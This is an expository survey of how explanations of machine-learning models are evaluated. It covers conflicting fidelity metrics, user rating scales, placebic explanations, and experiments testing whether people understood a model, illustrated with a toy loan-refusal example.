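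### Choices that change the ranking

A single metric can rank the same methods differently depending on the settings the researcher chooses. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the deletion metric to score more than 15 attribution methods on the same image classifier, changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking changed substantially with the replacement.

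They also proved that the ranking depends on how features are removed even with a linear model. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the best methods use both the feature's weight and its value, as occlusion and integrated gradients do. If it means adding random noise, the best methods report only the weight, as the plain gradient does. Suppose a lender adds 5 points per missed payment and 1 point per £1,000 of debt, and an applicant has one missed payment and £8,000 of debt. Setting the debt to zero removes 8 points and setting the missed payments to zero removes 5, so debt ranks first. But with debt counted in thousands of pounds, adding noise to the missed payments changes the score five times as much as adding the same amount to the debt, so missed payments rank first.

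Insertion gave much steadier rankings across baselines, but this is not a good reason to prefer it. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything the classifier had trained on. Methods did well if they quickly made the image look normal again.

The choice of data can also reverse a ranking. Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP with partial dependence, which sets one feature to each of its possible values in turn and averages the model's predictions. They proved that partial dependence gives the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent. SHAP did slightly worse on all five artificial datasets with independent features. It did better on 12 of 13 real datasets, where features are related, and its average lead was 0.096 on a scale where 1 means perfect reproduction of the model's predictions. A benchmark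 that used only artificial data with independent features would have ranked partial dependence first, which would be the wrong choice for most real uses.

### Agreement with experts

Some benchmarks score an explanation by how well it matches a reference that marks what an expert considers relevant, such as a tumour that a doctor has outlined on a scan. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) studied how the form of the reference and the type of metric affect the score. They used brain scans, chest scans, and artificial shapes in two and three dimensions. For each image, they drew the reference as a filled region, an outline, a box around the region and a single point. They scored four attribution methods against each form, once using the full range of attribution values (continuous metrics) and once using only the tenth of pixels with the highest values (thresholded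 metrics).

Counting only the top features can change which attribution scores better. Suppose a loan officer marks missed payments and debt as the relevant factors. The correct attribution puts 89% of its weight on those two. Another puts 95% on missed payments, 2% on debt and 3% on the job, so it scores better on the share of weight given to the marked factors, with 97%. But if only the top two features count, the correct attribution scores better because its top two match the officer's exactly, while the other selects missed payments and the job.

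The same kind of reversal occurred on the brain scans. Guided GradCAM, a more detailed version of GradCAM, had the best average result against all four reference forms with continuous metrics, but plain GradCAM was best against all four with thresholded metrics. The ranking also depended on the form of the reference. On the two-dimensional shapes, with continuous metrics, integrated gradients did best against the filled region and Guided GradCAM did best against the outline.

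For each method, Karagoz and colleagues also ranked the four reference forms by how well the method did against each one, relative to the other methods. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, to compare the rankings from continuous metrics with those from thresholded metrics. τ was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. On the chest scans, the most favourable reference form differed between the two kinds of metric for three of the four methods, although only 50 of these scans had annotations.

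The choice of threshold had little effect on the pointing game, because the most important pixel is kept at any threshold. It had a moderate effect on overlap and a large one on a measure of the distance between the explanation and the reference. Karagoz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these scores establishes fidelity.

### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that fidelity metrics disagree because the idea of fidelity is incomplete. An explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are true, but a list of numbers can be read as different claims. "Missed payments 5, debt 3, job 1" could mean that removing the missed payments would lower the score by 5, or only that missed payments matter more than debt, or that these two are the main reasons for the refusal. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

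To make the differences visible, they rewrote eight published metrics in a common form. Each metric specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The metrics fall into three groups according to the claim they test:

- The attributions predict or track changes in the score (infidelity, faithfulness correlation).
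- Changing the features that the explanation picks out moves the score (deletion-type metrics).
- Those features are enough to support the score, or changing the others leaves it alone (sufficiency, insertion).

They also built a four-feature model for which a different explanation ranks first on each of three metrics. The model's score for the full input is 20. The table gives the result for each explanation's top two features.

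| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only these two left (higher is better) | Score with these two removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

The explanation in the top row gives the exact drop in the score when each feature is removed alone. But its top two features by themselves support almost none of the score, because this model's features work in combination. All nine numbers are exact, so more data or computation would not bring the metrics into agreement. This is the strongest argument against treating the metrics as imperfect measurements of a single quantity.

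The example shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common. In DocXEval, sufficiency and the deletion measures ranked methods similarly on average, although they belong to different groups. The argument also covers only tests that change a model's input and observe its output. Whether a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation is a question about what fidelity means, and choosing among these eight metrics would not settle it.

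Researchers can choose metrics to fit their claim. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that only ranks features, and the numbers it assigns do not correspond to changes in the score. The paper therefore focuses on metrics that test the ranking and leaves out those that assume attributions are linearly related to changes in the output.

### Conflicting explanations and conflicting scores

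*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) is about conflicts between explanations rather than between metrics. As Dembinsky and colleagues summarise it, different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model. A person who receives two such explanations does not know which reasons to believe. Conflicting metrics instead leave the researcher unsure which explanation to prefer.

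Both problems occurred in the toy example when the reference changed from an applicant with no marks to the average of a pool in which most people had missed payments. Missed payments matter most in one attribution and least in the other, and each attribution gets the better deletion score when the metric uses the same reference as that attribution.

Methods that score well on the same metrics can still give conflicting explanations. Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention were the three methods that most consistently did well in DocXEval. Saifullah and colleagues used all three to find out what one model relied on when classifying scanned documents. Raw attention attributed up to 80% of the most important features to the page image, and occlusion also pointed mainly to the image, but integrated gradients pointed mainly to the text. A developer deciding whether the model needs the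 image would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method used.

### Whether disagreement makes metrics useless

Some researchers draw pessimistic conclusions from this kind of evidence. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, found that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, described by Sarpong and Commey, found that a method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

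Disagreement alone does not justify this conclusion. A lender who ranks applicants once by income and once by debt will get two different orders, and both may be useful. Fidelity and sparsity are at least as different as income and debt. Two fidelity metrics can also test different claims, as in the four-feature example. Disagreement counts against a metric only when both metrics are supposed to test the same claim under the same conditions.

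Researchers can also test a metric directly by damaging an explanation and checking whether the explanation's score gets worse. Selbæk and Hammer did this with six metrics. Infidelity failed this test when they shuffled an explanation's values, which is a fault in a measure of fidelity. The two sparsity measures gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. This is less surprising because sparsity formulas do not involve the model, and it is a problem only if someone reads sparsity as overall quality.

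Benchmarks encourage that reading when they average many metrics into one rank. The constant letter described earlier, which gives every applicant the same reasons, would rank higher in such an average because it is perfectly stable. Averaging also gives extra weight to a property that several metrics measure in nearly the same way. In DocXEval, an average over the fidelity metrics includes five that are strongly correlated. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting how much a method's ranks vary as well as their average, which at least shows readers where the metrics conflict.

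*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviews eleven surveys and finds that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts between metrics. It proposes that anyone who introduces a metric should state which property it measures, what it assumes, how a method could score well without being good, and which property takes priority if metrics conflict. Its sample card for the deletion metric gives deletion priority over insertion when the purpose is to find features the model needs, as in a safety audit.

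A computed score is objective in that anyone who uses the same model, input, baseline and formula will get the same number. But no calculation can determine whether a refusal letter should compare the applicant with an average customer or with someone who just got the loan, or whether it should divide up her points or tell her what to change. The lender has to decide what the letter is for, and should state that purpose before looking at the scores. Otherwise it could pick the baseline that favours the method it already uses.

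## Questionnaires on satisfaction and perceived understanding

The refused applicant in the toy credit model knows whether the lender's letter told her what she wanted to know. No program can work that out from the letter and the model, so researchers ask people like her, usually with a rating scale. A rating scale is a list of statements, called items. Each person rates how much they agree with each item on five or seven levels, and their score is the total or average of those ratings.

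### How researchers build and check a scale

A single question is quicker than a list, but researchers cannot tell how much of the answer reflects the explanation and how much the wording of the question. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) note in *Perceived System Predictability* that several items on the same subject at least let a researcher check how closely the answers correlate. Many ratings of explanations use items that nobody has checked this way.

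Content validity is whether experts think each item belongs in the scale. If n of N experts call an item necessary, its content validity ratio is:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio ranges from −1, when no expert calls the item necessary, to 1, when all of them do. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, consulted 15 experts about a translated scale and required a ratio of at least 0.49. An item therefore needed votes from at least 12 of the 15 experts, which gives a ratio of 0.6, because 11 votes give only 0.47.

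Internal consistency is the extent to which people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For M items, where sᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i and s² is the variance of people's totals:

α = M/(M − 1) · (1 − Σ sᵢ² / s²)

Suppose four refused applicants rate the letter's detail at 5, 5, 1 and 1. If they also rate its usefulness at 5, 5, 1 and 1, alpha is 1. If they rate its usefulness at 5, 1, 5 and 1, one answer doesn't help predict the other, and alpha is 0. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but not what that is. In the first case, the applicants could have answered as they did because two liked the letter's polite tone and two did not.

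Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the items on clarity form one group and the items on speed another, the scale has two factors and should give two scores. Researchers may also give the same people the questionnaire again some weeks later to see whether their scores are stable.

All of these checks use only people's answers to the scale or experts' opinions of it. Testing whether the ratings reflect anything else requires an outside criterion. A researcher can write some explanations badly on purpose and see whether they get lower scores. A more demanding test is to compare how well people say they understand the model with how well they predict its output.

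### Three scales for explanations

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, so the scale largely measures perceived understanding. Its eight items include whether the explanation "has sufficient detail", "is useful to my goals", and lets the user judge when to trust the system.

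At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people judged nine draft questionnaire items. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only negative item, about irrelevant details, because many of the judges found it confusing. All the remaining items are positive, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness gets the top score. In calculating validity ratios, Hoffman and colleagues counted votes for "useful but not essential" as well as "essential". Even so, the average ratios for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the recommended minimum is 0.50. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.86.

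Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and phone directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a large gap but only marginally significant with so few people. The printed figures are also inconsistent. Eight items allow at most 40 points, so the scores must come from another version of the scale, and the F statistic (0.455) does not fit the p value (below 0.08). None of the test explanations was about why a model gave a particular output. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but this is weak evidence for a scale that so many researchers have adopted.

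Researchers still use the scale, often with changes. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.746, which is adequate but lower than the original scale's. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) changes "my goals" to "the intended goals" in the item on whether the explanations are useful. A respondent could take the new wording to mean the designers' goals, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

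Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled the System Causability Scale on a ten-item usability questionnaire from 1986. They define causability as how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding in a particular setting. The items include "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" and "I could change the level of detail on demand." Each item is rated from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Scores therefore run from 0.2 to 1, and neutral ratings throughout give 0.6. The only data in the article are one doctor's ratings of a heart-disease risk calculator, which total 43 points, or 0.86.

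Attanasio and Mortezapour later had experts review an Italian translation of this scale. They dropped the item stating that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, which had a validity ratio of only 0.08. The item is odd for a user to answer because it is about other people. They also reworded three items and interviewed five students to check that the wording was clear. Scores on the nine-item version are not directly comparable with scores on the original. For example, the doctor's ratings on the remaining items add up to 40 out of 45, or 0.89. Attanasio and Mortezapour advise caution because they did not test whether scores are stable over time.

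Both scales suit a single explanation better than a conversation, in which an applicant might ask why the lender refused her and then what she should change. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, built an 18-item scale for whole sessions. They took 33 items from existing scales, including these two, added seven about interaction, and merged or removed overlapping ones, leaving 32. Thirteen experts then rated the items, and Wijekoon and colleagues kept those that at least ten considered relevant. The items include "The experience helped me make more informed decisions" and one about whether the session met all of the user's needs for explanation.

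In the main test, 238 people watched a video of a session with an AI system and imagined they were a student choosing courses or someone applying for welfare. About half saw a session that Wijekoon and colleagues had designed to be poor, for instance with explanations that did not match what the user wanted to know. Participants gave the good sessions an average of 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. When 35 students repeated the ratings four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76.

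Individual ratings distinguished the kinds of session much less clearly than averages did. A program that used one person's 18 answers to guess which kind of session they had seen was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scale is therefore better suited to comparing systems across many users than to judging one session. It is meant to measure whether a session answered the user's own question, which people watching someone else's session can't report.

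The table shows the checks reported by the papers that introduced the scales, plus the review of the Italian version.

| Check | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale | XEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the items | Yes, with mixed agreement | Italian version only | Yes, slightly below the usual standard |
| Internal consistency (alpha) | 0.86 | Not reported | 0.96 |
| Factor structure | Not reported | Not reported | One main factor |
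| Stable over time | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, over four weeks |
| Bad explanations score lower | Weak evidence from eight people | Not reported | Yes, with 238 people |
| Agrees with a test of understanding | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Whether people can rate several qualities separately

Wijekoon and colleagues assigned each XEQ item to one of four dimensions (learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement) and recommended scoring each dimension separately so that designers can see what needs work. Their factor analysis, however, showed a single dominant factor. Each item was strongly related to its own dimension, but this would happen even if people had only one overall impression of the session.

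Items meant to measure different qualities can also be close in meaning. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two kinds of explanation of why software had labelled a product review as fake or genuine, one a plain-language checklist and the other highlighting words in the review. They rated both on understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort, with two or three items for each quality. One trust item was about whether the explanation made them believe the AI had decided correctly, and one persuasiveness item was about whether it convinced them that the review was fake or genuine. Someone who agreed with one would probably agree with the other. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness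 and trust all rose and fell with overall satisfaction. If applicants rate a refusal letter highly for trust, clarity and usefulness, all three ratings may reflect the same favourable impression.

People can separate some qualities when the items are narrow enough. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) asks about input features and found two factors. One is whether the person understands the feature and how it is measured, and the other is whether it seems a sensible basis for the prediction. For example, a loan applicant may know what "less than a year in the current job" means and still not see why it should affect her loan. The factors had a correlation of 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categorical ones, so they overlap but are distinct.

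### What only the reader can report

Ratings can record whether an explanation has the right amount of detail for its reader. The sparsity metrics described earlier always give a more concentrated explanation a better score. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* instead used a scale from −2 ("too simple") to +2 ("too complex"), with the ideal at zero. Satisfied people mostly gave ratings near zero, while dissatisfied people more often chose either end. The right amount of detail depends on the reader, so a formula can't calculate it from the explanation alone.

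Questionnaires can also record whether the explanation answered the reader's question. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, such as how the system works, what it will do next, and why it did not do something else. In the toy case, the attribution of 5, 3 and 1 is perfectly accurate, but an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next time could reasonably disagree that it is "useful to my goals", while a loan officer checking the decision could reasonably agree. Sokol and Vogt are wary of ratings but call user studies indispensable for judging how informative, acceptable and usable explanations are.

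Some people don't want an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around roadworks every day and need not explain it each time. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach) presents scales that measure both how much transparency people need from a technology and how much they perceive, which helps to distinguish people who lack information from those who have no use for it.

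The way an explanation appears can also bother people. In a chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues briefly blurred everything on the screen except the newest messages whenever an explanation arrived. They suspected that this blur, which would not change a fidelity score, annoyed the players.

### Explanations with nothing in them

The main objection to ratings is that people may be satisfied with an explanation that tells them nothing. The idea goes back to a 1978 study in which the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had people ask to go first at a photocopier. Some gave a real reason, some gave none, and some said only that they had to make copies, which added no information. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but not when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues suggested that people consider the content of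 a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

They called such reasons placebic. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no useful information. In the toy case, it might read "We refused your application because its score did not meet our criteria."

Shymanski and colleagues tested placebic explanations of AI recommendations in two studies, released in November and December 2025. Both studies compared placebic explanations with no explanation and with "actionable" explanations, which contain information that people can use in later cases. People practised a task with or without explanations, took a test without them, and then rated the experience. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

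The first study taught two chess tactics, forks and pins, to people recruited online. After a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. The placebic group also saw an explanation such as "This move is the most advantageous", while the actionable group saw one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants got up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. The score for each puzzle was one divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds, so a player who took the minimum two moves and 30 seconds scored 0.129.

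The second study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used a task about US Social Security, the public pension system. The 189 participants, in three groups of 63, chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming to receive the most over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages. The placebic group also read an explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable group read, for example, that this person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get larger monthly payments. The test had ten more cases, with a bonus for accuracy.

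| Average test result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group in both studies. The difference between the actionable group and the group given no explanation was not significant in chess or for the average error on Social Security (p = 0.07), though the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses. The chess result is based on 208 test attempts by 70 of the 108 people who began practising, after Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts.

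In chess, placebic explanations seemed to help during practice, when the group given them scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. From practice to test, average scores fell by 21% in the placebic group and 7% in the group without explanations, but rose by 2% in the actionable group.

The ratings mostly did not show these differences. People in both studies rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the AI agent, and how much its explanations had helped them, using three seven-point items for each. In chess, none of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. But each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that the groups' ratings were the same.

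Shymanski and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test to the Social Security study, to check whether the placebic and actionable ratings were within half a point of each other. The ratings of satisfaction with the agent were, narrowly (p = 0.048). The other two ratings were neither significantly different nor shown to be equivalent. The rating of how much the explanations helped was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for the actionable ones.

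*Beyond Satisfaction* reports that users found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but this holds for only one of its three ratings. Two of that rating's three items are about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it, and only one mentions explanations. The study gives good evidence that how much people enjoy an AI agent is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations, but it doesn't show whether people can recognise a useful explanation when asked about it directly.

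Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither study found this. In the Social Security study, the group without explanations could rate only the practice, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the placebic group. These results are therefore less extreme than one might expect from the photocopier study. Useful explanations did not clearly satisfy people more than no explanation either.

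Shymanski and colleagues summarise earlier results, which are also mixed. A 2019 study of a nutrition app found that placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones. Another 2019 study, on image classification, found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless explanations.

### The weak link between ratings and test results

The Social Security study also compared each person's ratings with their test errors. The correlation was −0.39 for satisfaction with the practice and −0.32 for how much they felt the explanations helped, so people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings account for about 15% and 10% of the variance in error. The correlation for satisfaction with the agent was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

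Even the two modest correlations may overstate how well people can judge what they have learned. The program showed them their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. Someone who had just earned a good bonus had an obvious reason to say the practice had prepared her well. Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that people rated the experience according to how well they had done rather than which explanations they had received.

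People can rate their understanding too highly before they are tested on it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how familiar things work until they have to explain them in detail. Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion with AI explanations in 2021. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who saw explanations of individual outputs, especially those who did not know the subject, thought they understood the system although the explanations were not enough for that. They rated their understanding lower after a test on how the system worked.

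The toy attribution could have the same effect. An applicant who reads "missed payments 5, debt 3, job 1" may feel she now knows how the lender decides, and may not notice that the cut-off is missing until someone asks her to predict a decision.

### Making ratings more informative

Shymanski and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with placebic ones rather than with no explanation. Suppose applicants rate a refusal letter with reasons 5.6 out of 7 on average, a letter without reasons 4.1, and a letter with a placebic paragraph 5.4. Most of the 1.5-point gain then came from having a paragraph there at all, and only 0.2 points can be due to the content of the reasons. Without the placebic letter, the lender could have credited the reasons with the whole gain. The placebic letter takes little effort to write, and it is useful even if it scores no better than the letter without reasons,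 because the lender then knows that any gain is not due to the mere presence of an explanation.

It also helps to ask about a specific need. In the Social Security study, ratings of how much the explanations helped were somewhat related to test results, while enjoyment of the agent was hardly related to them. Schuff and colleagues built a scale for one perception, how predictable a system seems. They started with 60 items and kept six, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They validated the scale with 200 people, then gave it to 200 more who were using a program that labels the sentiment of texts. They compared this second group's ratings with how well people predicted the program's output.

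People who found the program more predictable did predict it better, but those who reported more trust in it predicted it worse. Trust ratings would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing how well people could predict the program. The three explanation scales lack an outside criterion like this test.

The same study shows the limits of even a well-built scale. Adding explanations changed how predictable people found the program but not how well they predicted it. When the program behaved more randomly, people predicted it less well but did not rate it as less predictable. The ratings gave some information about which people understood the program, but not about which version of the program or which explanation helped them understand it, which is what most evaluations of explanations are meant to find out. Similarly, in the Social Security results, people's ratings were modestly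 related to their errors but did not clearly differ between useful and empty explanations.

Schuff and colleagues argue that people's perceptions are worth measuring even when they are wrong. They cite a study in which university students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The teachers could address this only because someone had asked the students how much they felt they had learned. A lender could have a similar problem with a letter that accurately explains a refusal. An applicant who could pass a test on the letter but feels she has not understood it may never challenge the refusal.

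## Experiments that test what people understood

An applicant who says she understands a refusal letter is reporting her perceived understanding. To measure her demonstrated understanding, a researcher has to give her a task with a right answer. Researchers commonly use two performance tests. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output. In a test of decision accuracy, people make the decision themselves after seeing the model's output, and the researcher counts how often they decide correctly.

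Forward simulation and tests of decision accuracy can have opposite right answers. Suppose the lender's model refuses someone with 9 points who would have repaid the loan. A volunteer in a forward simulation is correct to predict the refusal, while a loan officer in a test of decision accuracy is correct to overrule the model.

### Why the model's output must stay hidden

Forward simulation tests understanding only if people can't read the answer off the explanation. Someone who sees the toy attribution of 5, 3 and 1 and knows the cut-off of 6 can add up the numbers and answer "refused", even if the numbers have no labels. A counterfactual makes it even easier, because "without the missed payments she would have got the loan" implies that the lender refused her.

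Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many methods have this problem. LIME's display, for example, includes a predicted probability. They designed a test with four safeguards:

- People study explanations of some cases and predict the output for other cases.
- They make the same predictions beforehand, having seen the study cases without explanations, so that any gain is due to the explanations.
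- The model is right in half the test cases and wrong in the other half. Otherwise, someone who knew the subject could ignore the model, guess the truth, and be right as often as the model is.
- People have to answer every case, so a method gets no advantage from explaining only a few cases well.

They also ran counterfactual simulation tests, in which people see a case with its output and explanation, then predict what the output would be if the case were changed. In the toy example, a volunteer would learn why the lender refused the applicant and then say what would happen if she cleared her debt.

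Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using film reviews and census records. LIME raised students' accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points. No other result was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no method worked. The two significant results are therefore only modest evidence that those methods help.

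Results also depend on whether people can see the explanation while they answer. Hase and Bansal took the study cases away before the forward test, and some students found it hard to remember what they had learned. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested 340 people on models that classify wines and mushrooms. Some people received a weight for each feature and others a decision tree, a set of if-then rules. Accuracy fell significantly when people had to recall the rules instead of reading them, but not when they had to recall the weights. Weights helped most with the wines, and rules helped most with the mushrooms. A forward simulation result therefore applies to a particular format, dataset and test procedure.

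### Scoring decisions separately when the model is wrong

In a test of decision accuracy, people see the model's output, so if the model is right in 75% of cases, someone who always accepts its output scores 75% without reading the explanations. Researchers therefore need a separate score for the cases where the model is wrong, to measure overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why it matters to score responses to incorrect advice separately. Adding written explanations to AI advice increased how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell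 good advice from bad.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a bias towards one answer. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 people a photograph, its true label and an explanation of the model's output, but not the output itself. People had to say whether the model had classified the photograph correctly, which it had in half the cases. Their accuracy was 60% with GradCAM heatmaps and 56% with SHAP heatmaps. When the model was right, people recognised this 78% of the time with GradCAM and only 34% of the time with SHAP. When it was wrong, the figures were about 42% and 78%. People mostly believed the model when they saw GradCAM's heatmaps and mostly doubted it when they saw SHAP's. Showing people how confident the model was in its top three answers gave 70% accuracy, higher than any of the five heatmap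 methods.

### An experiment with four levels of fidelity

These experiments compare methods or formats, so they can't isolate the effect of fidelity. Real methods that differ in fidelity usually also produce explanations that look different. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead set fidelity at four levels and kept the explanations' appearance the same.

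The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw a series of line charts and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Every chart was a random wiggly line of 200 points to which they had added a peak (Class A) or a dip (Class B). The peak or dip was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. The random wiggles were about as large, so it was hard to find without help.

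A heatmap in the style of a feature attribution showed where to look but not whether the line went up or down there, so people couldn't tell the class from the heatmap alone. They had to look at the line under the highlighted area and work out that a peak meant Class A.

Baer and colleagues used no actual AI. They generated the charts and their classes themselves, so they knew which region determined each class. They lowered fidelity by sliding the heatmap sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true region. At 55%, about 16 of the 30 highlighted points were still correct. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. Participants first did 20 training trials, in which the program showed the classification attributed to the AI after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without this feedback.

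| Overlap | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, or 10 right answers out of 20. People with perfect heatmaps averaged 13.8 right answers, and people at the lowest level averaged 10.5.

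### How large a drop the experiment could rule out

Because a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups did equally well, Baer and colleagues tested each drop in accuracy in two ways. An ordinary test checked whether there was a drop at all. A non-inferiority test checked whether they could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more, which is two extra errors in 20 trials. If d is the lower-fidelity group's mean minus the higher-fidelity group's mean, and SE is the standard error of that difference, the two test statistics are:

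t₀ = d / SE

t₁ = (d + 0.10) / SE

A strongly negative t₀ is evidence of a drop, and a strongly positive t₁ is evidence that any drop is smaller than 0.10. The table gives the p value for each test, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Comparison | Drop in accuracy | p: is there a drop? | p: is it smaller than 0.10? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.206 | Inconclusive |
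| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | 0.0001 | 0.886 | Meaningful drop |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | below 0.0001 | 0.956 | Meaningful drop |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.267 | Meaningful drop |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | 0.232 | 0.001 | No meaningful difference |

Baer and colleagues call a drop meaningful if it is statistically significant and could be 0.10 or more. The estimated drop between the 85% and 70% levels is less than 0.10, but the true drop could be larger.

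Neither test found a significant difference between 100% and 85%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so losing 15% of the overlap might lower people's scores by three right answers in 20 or not at all. The interval is wide mainly because scores varied so much at these two levels, which gave a standard error of 0.042. With the standard error of 0.026 found for the two lowest levels, the observed drop of 0.066 would have been significant. The result is not evidence that a small loss of fidelity is harmless.

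Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% fidelity, below which further losses make little difference. But accuracy at 70% fidelity was already close to guessing, so it had almost no room to fall. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% fidelity and from 85% to 70%. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would therefore fit the data about equally well. Either way, fidelity affects understanding unevenly, since the same 15-point loss of overlap clearly lowered accuracy at one point on the scale and had little effect at another.

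### Good predictions from people who named the wrong rule

The 51 people who saw perfect heatmaps averaged 0.690, but few scored close to that. Their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance, and 23 people scored at least 0.8 (16 right answers). At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 0.75. Lower fidelity therefore mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. It is unclear why so many people failed even with perfect heatmaps. They may not have known what to do with the heatmap. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted areas and not the line underneath.

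Participants who predicted well did not always identify the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 correctly said that the AI used peaks or dips, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. Luck can't explain their scores, because someone who guesses gets 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. The 11 who didn't name peaks or dips may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. Baer and colleagues also note that short answers about abstract charts are hard to classify. Two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of the answers.

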